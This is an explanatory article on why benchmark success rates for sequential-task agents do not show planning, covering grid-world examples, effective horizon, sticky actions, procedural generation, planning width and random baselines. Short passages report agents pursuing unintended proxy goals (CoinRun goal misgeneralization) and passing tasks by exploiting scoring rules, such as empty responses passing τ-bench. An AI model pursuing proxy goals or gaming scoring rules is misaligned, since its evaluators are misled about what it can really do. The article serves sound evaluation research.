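# Task success and goal-directed competence in agents trained on sequential tasks

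## What a success rate on a sequential task reports

A sequential task takes several actions in order, and earlier actions affect what later ones can achieve. Examples include rebooking a flight on an airline's website and steering a robot through a building with locked doors. AI researchers assemble such tasks into benchmarks, run software agents on them, and usually publish the success rate as the one headline number. The success rate is the share of complete attempts that the benchmark's scoring rule counts as passed. A high success rate is sometimes a sign that the agent plans ahead, as readers often assume, but an agent can also get the same score on many sequential tasks by following rules that happen to work for those tasks.

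Psychologists argued about what a rat's success in a maze shows long before anyone asked the same question about software. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) recounts the dispute. Both camps accepted that rats made fewer errors with practice and reached the goal sooner. Stimulus-response theorists attributed this to stronger connections between what the rat sensed and how it moved. Edward Tolman thought that the rats learned a map of the maze and steered by it. Both theories predicted the improvement, so psychologists had to devise other experiments to decide between them.

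### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and the *environment* is everything outside it that the actions affect. A *state* is the situation at one moment, for example where the agent is, what it carries and which doors are open. Each *action* takes the environment from one state to the next. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting state to the end. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward.

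A *policy* is the rule, learned or written by hand, that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write it π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. In their experiments an episode succeeds if its last state is the goal, and fails if the agent uses up a fixed number of steps first. Over N episodes that gives

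success rate = (number of episodes whose last state is the goal) / N

Only the last state enters the formula. How the policy arrived at its actions does not.

*Planning* means choosing actions by working out their consequences and comparing them with a goal. It needs a *world model*, which is information the agent holds that predicts which state follows each action. A *heuristic* is a rule that selects actions from cues without working out their consequences. Learning can produce something between planning and a heuristic. A *model-free* learner learns the value of actions directly from reward. After enough trials it has a number for each action in each state, and it takes the action with the largest number. The consequences of earlier actions shaped those numbers during training, but the agent doesn't work out consequences when it acts. A *model-based* learner learns what actions lead to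 and computes their value from that, for instance by searching a tree of possible futures. Dolan and Dayan treat model-free and model-based learning as ends of a spectrum, and on a familiar task both can end up with the same policy.

*Goal-directed competence* is the ability to reach a goal by selecting actions for their effects, even when the goal, route or surroundings change. Psychologists test for something close to this. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action is goal-directed, whether or not it succeeds, if it responds both to changes in what it causes and to changes in how much the result is worth.

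### One grid and three agents

*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes DoorKey, a task in MiniGrid, a widely used set of small grid worlds. The agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and travel to a goal on the other side of a wall. In a similar task in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent earns reward only for reaching the goal, not for picking up the key or opening the door.

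A small version is seven squares wide and five high. The agent starts in the top left corner, the key is in the bottom left corner, and the exit is in the bottom right corner. A wall fills the fourth column except for a locked door in the bottom row. The agent picks up the key by stepping on it and can't pass through the door without it. The shortest solution takes ten steps, four down and six right.

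Three agents attempt the task. The searching agent has a world model of the grid. Before it moves, it works out where each sequence of moves would lead and picks the shortest one that ends at the exit. The nearest-object agent has a list of useful objects (keys, doors, exits). It counts the squares to each as if there were no walls, steps towards the nearest, and crosses off each object after using it. The replaying agent repeats ten stored moves without looking at the grid.

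All three agents reach the exit every time, so all three score 100%. They also make the same ten moves, so we could not tell them apart even from a complete log of their actions. The observed behaviour has a probability of 1 under each of the three explanations, so observing it does not change their relative odds. Running another ten thousand episodes on this layout would only make the estimate of the success rate more precise.

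The agents behave differently from one another when something changes. In the last row of the table, reaching the exit no longer earns reward, nothing else on the grid earns any, and each agent receives this information before it starts.

| Layout | Searching agent | Nearest-object agent | Replaying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | exits in 10 steps | exits in 10 steps | exits in 10 steps |
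| Door two squares higher | exits in 14 steps | exits in 14 steps | walks into the wall |
| Door four squares higher | exits in 18 steps | stuck at the locked door | walks into the wall |
| Useless second key near the start | exits in 10 steps | exits in 12 steps | exits in 10 steps |
| Exit no longer wanted | stays put | walks to the exit | walks to the exit |

(The useless key is in the second column, two rows down from the top.)

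No single test condition separates all three agents by success rate. When the door is in the top row, it is three squares from the start and the key is four, so the nearest-object agent goes to the door first and pushes at it until time runs out. That agent would score 100% on a benchmark that always placed the door in the lower three rows, even though the layouts would vary and look like a fair test. When the key is useless, the agent takes two extra steps but succeeds just as often. Two of the changes separate the searching agent from the other two, since it is the only one that reaches the exit when the door is in the top row and the only one that stays put when the exit loses its value.

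A high success rate can hide moves towards a useless key, as happened when Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, on a text version of a key-and-door grid. The agent succeeded in all 100 episodes. When they removed the door, making the key useless, its success rate was still 98.9%. But it picked up the key in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. A perfect planner would collect a useless key only if it lay on a shortest route, and an agent that always fetched keys would have collected it in every episode, so the agent fits neither description. The researchers guess that the model associates keys with progress in games.

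### The inference, in premises

The step from success to planning is a short argument:

1. The agent succeeds at the task.
2. Success at the task requires planning.
3. So the agent plans.

The argument is valid, but its two premises need different kinds of evidence, and benchmarks mostly supply one kind. Running the agent provides evidence that it succeeds, but not that success requires planning, which is a claim about the task.

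Taken literally, the claim that a task requires planning is false of nearly every benchmark. If a task has a fixed goal and finitely many states, a table with the right action for each state solves it as well as any planner could. So "requires" has to mean something weaker, that no policy this agent could have stored or learned would pass without planning. That can be true when the layouts are too many and too new for a stored answer and no simple rule covers them, but someone has to show it. One hand-written rule that passes refutes the claim, while supporting it takes a serious search for such rules or a proof that there aren't any.

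Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turn both premises into requirements on the benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a pass is a success. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, and the scoring rule counted doing nothing as the right answer, so those passes required no planning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, a wrong fix can pass because the tests miss cases, so a pass doesn't establish that the agent succeeded.

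A stricter scoring rule helps with part of this. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may reach the goal after an illegal step, which a score based only on outcomes misses. They borrow the standard from automated planning: a plan is valid only if every action is possible in the state where the agent takes it and the final state satisfies the goal. They conclude that claims about planning need evidence from validated action traces. That evidence seems necessary, but it isn't enough. The replaying agent's ten moves are a valid plan by this definition even though the agent doesn't plan, because validity is a property of the sequence of actions, not of how the agent arrived at it.

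### Three questions that people run together

A success rate is direct evidence of whether an agent can do the task under the test conditions. People routinely also use it to judge whether the agent plans and which goal it is pursuing, though it is not direct evidence of either.

Experiments by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent can stay competent while pursuing a goal other than the intended one. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, which suggested that the coin had never been their goal. Another of their games has keys and chests, and gives a reward only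 for opening chests. An agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys was then tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, where it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Later work on the same game, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), calls a level "distinguishing" when the intended goal and the substitute require different behaviour. Most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests don't distinguish much, so success on them gives almost no evidence about which goal the agent has, since an agent that values keys for themselves still ends up opening the chests.

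None of this shows that the CoinRun agent plans, either. "Keep moving right and jump over things" is a perfectly good heuristic.

More observation doesn't automatically fix the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a policy can be split into a planning algorithm and a reward function in more than one way. The ten moves on the grid fit a good planner whose goal is the exit, a perverse planner that wants to stay away from the exit but always picks the worst available action, and a mechanism that makes those ten moves whatever its goal. The paper also showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out every wrong split, including some that would be harmful to act on. An observer has to assume something that the behaviour can't establish, such as that the agent is roughly competent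 at getting what it wants. The last row of the table also relies on such an assumption, namely that each agent had taken in the news about the exit.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a milder version of the same difficulty, which is how to distinguish an agent directed at one goal from an agent directed at a more specific one. An agent trying to "reach the exit" and an agent trying to "reach the exit within ten steps" look identical on the original grid.

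Reading the plan that a language-model agent writes out doesn't settle the question about planning, and a high success rate is poor evidence that the written plan was good. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared the judged quality of such plans with task success and found a correlation of at most 0.181 in absolute value. With DeepSeek-V4, the highest-rated style of plan had a success rate of 0.64, while a lower-rated style reached 0.91. The paper's explanation is that a plan also has to suit the task and its environment, which a rating of the plan by itself leaves out.

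### Errors in both directions

The familiar mistake is to credit an agent with competence it lacks. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the standard example of Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues his owner unknowingly gave.

The same paper describes an example of the opposite mistake. Early studies concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects, because dogs did badly when an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, so they tracked it instead of the reward. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

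This mistake is easy to build into a benchmark. If the door of the example grid is in the top row and every episode stops at 15 steps, the searching agent scores zero, as does every other agent, because the shortest solution takes 18. Other causes of failure are less visible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that can't answer in the format a test requires, yet may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. An agent may also fail while using all its abilities to pursue the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal. By that definition, an agent that is bad at measuring blocks can build the wrong tower and still be fully goal-directed.

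Psychologists distinguish performance (how well behaviour meets some standard) from competence (the capacity to meet it under ideal conditions), and with human subjects they are wary of good and bad scores alike. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost exclusively when scores are good, so they guard against wrongly inferring competence from success but not incompetence from failure. The inference from failure also relies on an unstated assumption about the task, namely that an agent with the competence would have passed it.

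## Tasks that short-sighted or memorised behaviour can solve

Whether success requires planning depends on the task, so researchers can study this before they train any agent. They look for a simpler method that succeeds, such as looking one step ahead or replaying a stored list of moves. Such methods tend to work when good moves already look good after one step, when the task repeats exactly, when it has only a few layouts, or when the agent can finish its subgoals one at a time.

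### How far ahead an agent has to look

An agent that chooses among A actions at each of T steps has A^T possible action sequences. In the worst case, only one sequence earns any reward, and the agent gets no feedback along the way to help find it. It then has to try about half of the sequences to have an even chance of finding the right one. With three actions and 50 steps, that is more than 10²³ attempts. Yet reinforcement learning agents solve many tasks of this size in a few million steps while exploring mostly at random.

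Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, explain the gap by asking what happens when an agent takes one deliberate action and then acts at random. The random policy picks every available action with equal probability. Its Q-function gives the total reward to expect after a particular action:

Q_t(s, a) = expected total reward from step t to step T, if the agent takes action a in state s at step t and acts at random from then on

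An agent can act on these values by always taking the action with the largest one. This rule seems likely to perform poorly, because the values assume that every later move is random, and a competent agent would not move randomly. To measure how well the rule works, the researchers built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of video games with computer-generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid. They recorded every state of every task and where each action leads, so they could compute the values exactly. They also trained an agent on each task for five million steps with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm.

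| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice on random-policy values is optimal | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| Greedy choice is not optimal | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

The greedy rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 80 of those (77%) and 15 of the other 51 (29%), for a total of 95.

A small task shows why the rule can work. The agent moves left or right three times and scores a point for every right, but receives the total only at the end. If it acts at random after the first move, it can expect 1 + 1 = 2 points from starting with right and 0 + 1 = 1 from starting with left, so it goes right. Right also has the higher expected total at the next two steps, so the agent ends with the maximum of 3. The reward arrives two steps after the first choice, but the agent never has to plan those steps, because random play adds the same expected amount to both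 options.

The greedy rule can miss a large reward when a dead end offers a smaller one sooner. For example, going left at the first step might lead to a room with 3 points and nothing else to do, while going right leads into a corridor with 10 points at the far end, which the agent gets only if it goes right twice more. Random play makes both of those moves correctly only a quarter of the time, so going right is worth 10 × ¼ = 2.5 points. An agent following the greedy rule therefore goes left, which is worth 3.

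Looking one step further fixes this. Right followed by right, and then a random move, is worth 10 × ½ = 5, which beats 3. Laidlaw and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. At each step of the episode it does the following:

1. List every sequence of k actions from the current state.
2. Play each sequence m times, finishing every attempt with random actions (a random rollout).
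3. Average the total reward for each sequence.
4. Keep the first action of the best sequence and move on to the next step.

There are A^k sequences, so GORP uses T² × A^k × m steps of experience in total. The effective horizon H combines the depth of the search and the number of rollouts in one exponent:

H = the smallest value, over all k, of k + log_A(m_k)

Here m_k is the number of rollouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy when it searches to depth k. GORP then needs T² × A^H environment steps in total, while the worst case grows with A^T. In the corridor example, k = 2 is enough. If the corridor required ten correct moves after the first, GORP would have to try all 1,024 sequences of ten actions before the corridor looked better than the room.

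The room with 3 points matters in this example. The paper proves that if a deterministic task rewards only reaching a goal, as all 33 MiniGrid tasks do, the greedy rule on exact values is always optimal. This is because an action has a value above zero exactly when the goal can still be reached after it. The result covers the key-and-door grid from the previous section. Even with the door in the top row, where the nearest-object agent gets stuck, an agent with a table of random-policy values would reach the exit before time ran out, though perhaps not by the shortest route. It would choose each action by looking up values, without working out consequences as it acted.

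Estimating exact values can take many rollouts, though. If only one sequence of 20 left-or-right moves reaches the goal, the correct first move is worth 1/524,288, and nearly every batch of rollouts will return zero for both moves. One step of lookahead would be enough with exact values, but the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. Many tasks have a much shorter effective horizon. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, it is at most 10.2. PPO solved that task in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps. DQN, an earlier algorithm that learns action values from the screen, also solved it in under 1.5 million.

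Across the dataset, the number of steps predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would solve a task at all. These results may partly reflect the short episodes, which leave less room for delayed consequences. To keep the number of states manageable, the researchers cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, and in most of the Atari games the agent acts only twice a second. They also tested seven full-length Atari games, but couldn't compute exact values for these and could only compare learning curves. GORP did better than both PPO and DQN on two of the games and better than at least one of them on three more, which suggests that short episodes don't fully explain the results.

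GORP returns a fixed list of actions, so it is little use when the same action can lead to different states. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis by making all 155 tasks random, with a 25% chance at each step that the environment repeated the agent's previous action. In more than half of the tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return, and in many more a few steps of lookahead were enough.

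Their replacement for GORP, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the reward that follows each action under random play. It needs a network because an agent may never see the same state twice, so it can't just average the rewards it observed there. SQIRL then improves the predictions a few times by assuming that the next action is the best one instead of a random one. The amount of data it needs depends on k and on the gap Δ between the values of the best and next-best actions. The effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²), so halving the gap quadruples the data required. Given five million steps per task, PPO solved 96 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved no task on which both PPO and DQN failed.

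These results describe tasks and don't show what a trained network computes. A network that PPO has trained on Freeway might hold something like the random policy's values, or it might look thirty steps ahead, and either would produce the same score. The strong correlation means that the same tasks are hard for PPO and GORP, which could be true even if they work by quite different mechanisms. But for about two-thirds of a large sample of standard tasks, the results do undercut the premise that success requires planning. Success on the other 51 tasks doesn't imply planning either. PPO solved 15 of them, and the paper reports that a few steps of lookahead on the random policy's values solved the same 15.

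### Games that repeat exactly

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the software most researchers use to run agents on Atari games, each game originally started in the same state, and the same actions always produced the same result. An agent could therefore do well by replaying a stored list of button presses without using the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe the Brute, an algorithm that some of them wrote to exploit determinism in the games. It stores each sequence of actions and screens it has been through since the start of the game as a separate entry in a tree. It replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally inserting a random action in search of a better one. Because it treats each sequence separately, it learns nothing that it could use in a slightly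 different situation. In an earlier test, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

As a remedy, the paper recommends sticky actions, the same noise that the stochastic version of BRIDGE uses. At each step, the game has a fixed probability, usually 25%, of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without the noise.

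| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute beats DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, and would probably seem the more competent player from those scores alone. Sticky actions cut the Brute's Asterix score by 96%. DQN's score falls by 11% on Asterix and hardly changes on the other games, so its scores on these games didn't depend on a memorised sequence.

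Noise of this kind harms some stored sequences more than others. The replaying agent from the previous section moves down four times and then right six times. Repeating an action makes no difference in the middle of a straight run, where the next action is the same, so only the turn is at risk. If the grid repeats "down" at that point, the agent bumps into the bottom wall, moves right five times instead of six, and stops one square short of the exit. With 25% stickiness, it still succeeds in 75% of episodes. In a game that needs twenty changes of action, each at exactly the right moment, the same agent would succeed about 0.3% of the time.

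In contrast, sticky actions barely affect the nearest-object agent. If its turn comes a step late, it observes its new position, continues from there and exits in 11 steps. An agent with a table of the right move for each square does the same. Sticky actions test whether an agent responds to what it observes. An agent can do that without working out the consequences of its actions, so success under sticky actions is no evidence of planning.

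Some other ways of adding randomness are even weaker. Researchers have made agents wait a random number of frames before play begins, or started them from positions taken from human games. After that first state, the game is as predictable as before, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. Waiting makes no difference in Freeway.

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, found that the noise from sticky actions typically lowered the scores of DQN and of Rainbow, a later algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN, but Rainbow still scored higher. They also report that the original published results for DQN, Rainbow and two related algorithms were obtained without sticky actions. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, re-ran Rainbow under stricter rules, and its median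 score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% of the human world record. Their rules added sticky actions, removed the signal that the agent had lost a life and gave it all 18 joystick actions, so the drop doesn't measure memorisation alone.

### Too few levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic objection to sticky actions in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Procgen. They argue that such noise only superficially addresses the problem, which is that the agent keeps meeting nearly identical states. An agent can respond to the screen and still depend on having seen almost the same screen before. Testing for this requires levels the agent has never played.

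Some of the same researchers had already run such a test on CoinRun, the game from the previous section in which the agent runs towards a coin. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) generated sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, trained a separate agent on each set, and measured how often each agent got the coin on its training levels and on new levels from the same generator. They ran a similar test on random mazes, in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine squares around itself. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by one of their network designs.

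| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | not run | not run |
| 500 | 99% | 80% | not run | not run |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 92% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% | 93% | 78% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 87% |
| 64,000 | not run | not run | 99% | 98% |

The success rate on CoinRun's training levels is nearly the same in every row, so we can't use it to judge how much the agent depends on familiar levels. The agent trained on 100 levels fails a third of the new ones. Agents need far more variety in mazes than in CoinRun before they do as well on new levels as on training levels, and training on 1,000 different mazes still leaves a gap of 24 percentage points.

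An agent can solve a new level without understanding it. To set the bottom of the scoring scale for Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with the screen blanked out to see what score was trivially achievable. In CoinRun the blind agent scored 5 out of a possible 10, which corresponds to reaching the coin in about half the levels. The Procgen version of CoinRun is later and somewhat different, so the number doesn't carry over exactly, but an agent could probably achieve part of the 67% in the first row of the table without recognising anything.

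The Procgen paper repeated the experiment on 16 games with up to 100,000 levels each. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In one variation, which imitated how agents had trained on Atari, the agent played the same levels in a fixed order and moved on only after finishing each one. In most games it became good at the first several levels, which looked like progress. But when the researchers shuffled the order so that it met levels from the whole range, they found it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

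Noise during training helps somewhat against memorisation. Earlier work on grid mazes had found that sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to stop agents memorising levels. In CoinRun, though, Cobbe and colleagues improved results on new levels by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training. This helped more than any standard remedy for overfitting that they tried. They expect the benefit to vary a lot between games and to be smaller in games that are already highly random.

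These experiments are from 2018 and 2019, and the agents were small networks trained from scratch on one game, so the percentages don't show what current systems can do. The problem persisted for years in agents of that kind. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reported that PPO still does significantly worse on new levels than on training levels in all the Procgen games.

An agent that does well on new levels can't be relying on memorised ones, but it may still be following a simple rule. The CoinRun agent trained on 16,000 levels solves 98% of new ones, and running right and jumping over obstacles would explain most of that. A simple rule can also solve the mazes. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, so an agent that always follows the wall on one side eventually visits every square. It can therefore find the goal in a new maze without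 a map or any knowledge of where the goal is.

### Subgoals one at a time, and mistakes that the agent can undo

Researchers in automated planning write programs that search for solutions to explicitly described problems. They have asked for years why so many of their benchmark problems are easy, and their best answer uses a measure called width. In this field, a state is a list of facts, such as "block A is on block B" or "the gripper is empty". The width of a problem is roughly the number of facts a solver must track together.

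Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, give an exact definition. Take a set of combinations of facts. The set is admissible if it meets two conditions:

1. At least one combination in the set is true at the start.
2. Any shortest plan for a combination in the set either solves the whole problem optimally or becomes, with one more action, a shortest plan for another combination in the set.

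An admissible set is, in effect, a series of fact combinations that leads from the start to the goal, each one action from the next. Its size is the number of facts in its largest combination, and the width of the problem is the size of the smallest admissible set. A simple search called IW(k) can follow such a series without being given it in advance. It explores outwards from the start and discards any state that doesn't make some combination of up to k facts true for the first time. With N possible facts, it expands at most N^k states, and if the width is k or less, it finds a shortest solution.

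Width has little to do with the length of the solution. Clearing a block that has 50 others stacked on top of it takes 99 actions, because the agent has to pick up all 50 and put down all but the last. But the width is 1, and there are only about 2,700 possible facts, so IW(1) expands at most about 2,700 states out of a vastly larger number of possible arrangements. A benchmark with 99-step tasks may therefore require very little foresight.

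IW(k) is still a planner, since it works out where actions lead. So a small width shows that a little planning is enough, and to show that none is needed takes a rule that solves the whole class of problems. Bonet and Geffner give one for a task called Delivery, in which an agent on an open grid carries packages, one at a time, to a target square:

- If you hold nothing, step towards the nearest undelivered package.
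- If you hold nothing and are standing on a package, pick it up.
- If you hold a package, step towards the target.
- If you hold a package and are on the target, drop it.

These four rules solve every Delivery problem, with any number of packages on a grid of any size, and none of them requires planning beyond the next action. The width is 2 with one package but grows without bound as packages are added, because finding the shortest solution means considering all the packages together. The rules avoid that difficulty by delivering the packages one at a time, though the resulting route may be longer than necessary.

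Planning programs use the same shortcut. *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (2021) describes a method that searches until it has reduced the number of unmet goals, then starts a new search from there. In practice it tracks at most two or three facts together, so it quickly either solves the problem or fails. The shortcut works when finished subgoals stay finished. In an example from *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020), an agent has to visit every square of a grid. No later move can undo a visit, so going to one unvisited square after another always works, and each of these small problems has width 1.

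Some block-stacking problems are different because counting unmet goals doesn't divide them into easy pieces. In one, block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. An agent that goes for the quickest subgoal puts B on C straight away, but A is then at the bottom of a pile of three, and the agent has to take B off again to reach it. If the agent instead starts by putting A on B, it can't then lift B onto C without removing A.

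In block-stacking problems, every move is reversible, so the agent can undo any mistake. It can solve every such problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the tower from the bottom up, which moves each block at most twice. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard in general, so the same problems can be trivial or very demanding, depending on whether the solution must be short. If a benchmark counts any finished tower as a pass and sets a generous step limit, this simple rule scores 100%.

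Short-sighted choices become expensive when the agent can't take them back. *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that working through the goals one at a time isn't effective everywhere, since a subproblem can have high width or no solution at all. A small change to Delivery is enough to produce the second kind of failure. Put the target at one end of a corridor, packages 4 and 7 squares away from it, and the agent 5 squares away, with fuel for 17 moves. The four rules send the agent to the nearer package first:

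- Nearer package first: 1 + 4 + 7 + 7 = 19 moves
- Farther package first: 2 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 17 moves

The agent that follows the rules runs out of fuel two squares from the target while carrying the second package. An agent that compares the two orders before it moves delivers both. A step limit can have the same effect as limited fuel, so the choice of limit partly determines whether a benchmark distinguishes the two agents. However, an agent could also pass this test by following another simple rule, "fetch the farther package first".

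## Random-choice and do-nothing baselines

A random agent is simpler than any of the rules in the previous section. It picks among the available actions by chance and ignores everything it observes. Its success rate, under the same rules and scoring as the agent being tested, is the random-choice baseline, or chance level. (An agent that acts greedily on the random policy's values is not a random agent, and can play optimally.) Even on a long task, chance success can be close to zero or close to 100%.

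### Five rooms with three doors each

Suppose an agent has to get through five rooms in a row. Each room has three doors, only one of which leads on, and opening a wrong door ends the episode. A random agent picks the right door a third of the time, so the chance level for getting through all five rooms is (1/3)⁵ = 1/243, or about 0.4%.

Now suppose that a wrong door sends the agent back to the first room, and that the agent gets 200 attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 242/243, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

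1 − (242/243)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56

Finally, suppose that a wrong door leaves the agent where it is, and that it may open 30 doors in total. It then needs five right picks out of 30, and they don't have to be consecutive. It fails only if it makes four or fewer:

1 − Σ C(30, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(30−k), summed over k = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.99

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 30 picks are right.

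| A wrong door | Limit | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| ends the episode | one attempt | 0.4% |
| sends the agent back to the start | 200 attempts | 56% |
| leaves the agent in the same room | 30 doors | 99% |

The pattern depends mostly on how much progress an agent loses when it makes an error, not on the different limits. The agent that goes back to the start gets 200 attempts, which amount to roughly 300 doors, while the agent that stays put can open only 30. If both were limited to 30 doors, the agent that goes back to the start would succeed about 7% of the time, against 99% for the agent that stays put.

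The length of a task doesn't determine how often a random agent succeeds. Suppose each room has three doors and only one leads onward. An agent that picks doors at random gets through twenty rooms more than 99% of the time if it has 100 tries and no penalty for a wrong door. With a single room and a single try, it succeeds 33% of the time. Many website tasks are closer to the first case, since an agent that clicks the wrong link can usually go back and click another.

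### Choosing the random agent

An agent can act "at random" in several ways, and which one is used can affect its success rate as much as the rule for errors does. Consider the version of the task in which a wrong door leaves the agent in the same room and it has 30 turns. Suppose its controller has three buttons for the doors and three that only use up a turn. An agent that picks uniformly among the legal actions presses only the door buttons and succeeds 99% of the time, while one that picks uniformly among all six buttons succeeds 58% of the time. If a useless button ended the episode, as an invalid command does in some benchmarks, the second agent would have to find the right door in every room before pressing a useless button. With one right door and three useless buttons, it would do this a quarter of the time in each room, so its chance of getting through all five rooms would fall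 to (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

A third kind of random agent keeps each choice for several turns. This works badly in this task because the agent wastes turns on a door that has just failed. An agent that holds each choice for five turns makes only six choices in 30 turns. If no two neighbouring rooms have the same correct door, each choice gets the agent through at most one room, and at least five of the six choices must be correct. The agent then succeeds 1.8% of the time.

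In tasks that involve moving through space, a random agent usually does better if it repeats each action for several steps. An agent that steps left or right at random for 100 steps typically ends up about 10 squares from where it started, because most of its steps cancel out. If it keeps each randomly chosen direction for five steps, it typically ends up about 22 squares away. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-dimensional arena with 900 tasks based on animal experiments, in which one turn action rotates the agent by only 6 degrees. The paper's random agent picks one of nine actions and repeats it for about five steps.

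They simulate chance performance because an experiment like this can be too complex to calculate it directly. By their account, the random agent would have placed 60th of 64 in a competition held on these tasks, while their agent trained for 25 million steps with PPO, the algorithm from the previous section, would have placed 61st. They suggest that more training and a better training schedule could improve PPO's result. Without the random agent, though, a reader could easily have mistaken PPO's few successes for partial competence.

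Estimating the chance level by simulation also requires enough episodes. If the true level is 1/243, a random agent has a 66% chance of failing all of 100 episodes, and a researcher who stopped there would report a chance level of 0%. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in n episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 episodes.

A neural network with random weights is another kind of random agent. Once its weights are drawn, it always responds to the same observation in the same way, so the scores of many such networks show how common good policies are among simple ones. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) ran 10,000 untrained networks of each of three small designs on five popular control tasks and averaged each network's score over 20 episodes. One of the tasks was CartPole,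 in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. More than 3% of the simplest networks, which had only eight weights each, solved it.

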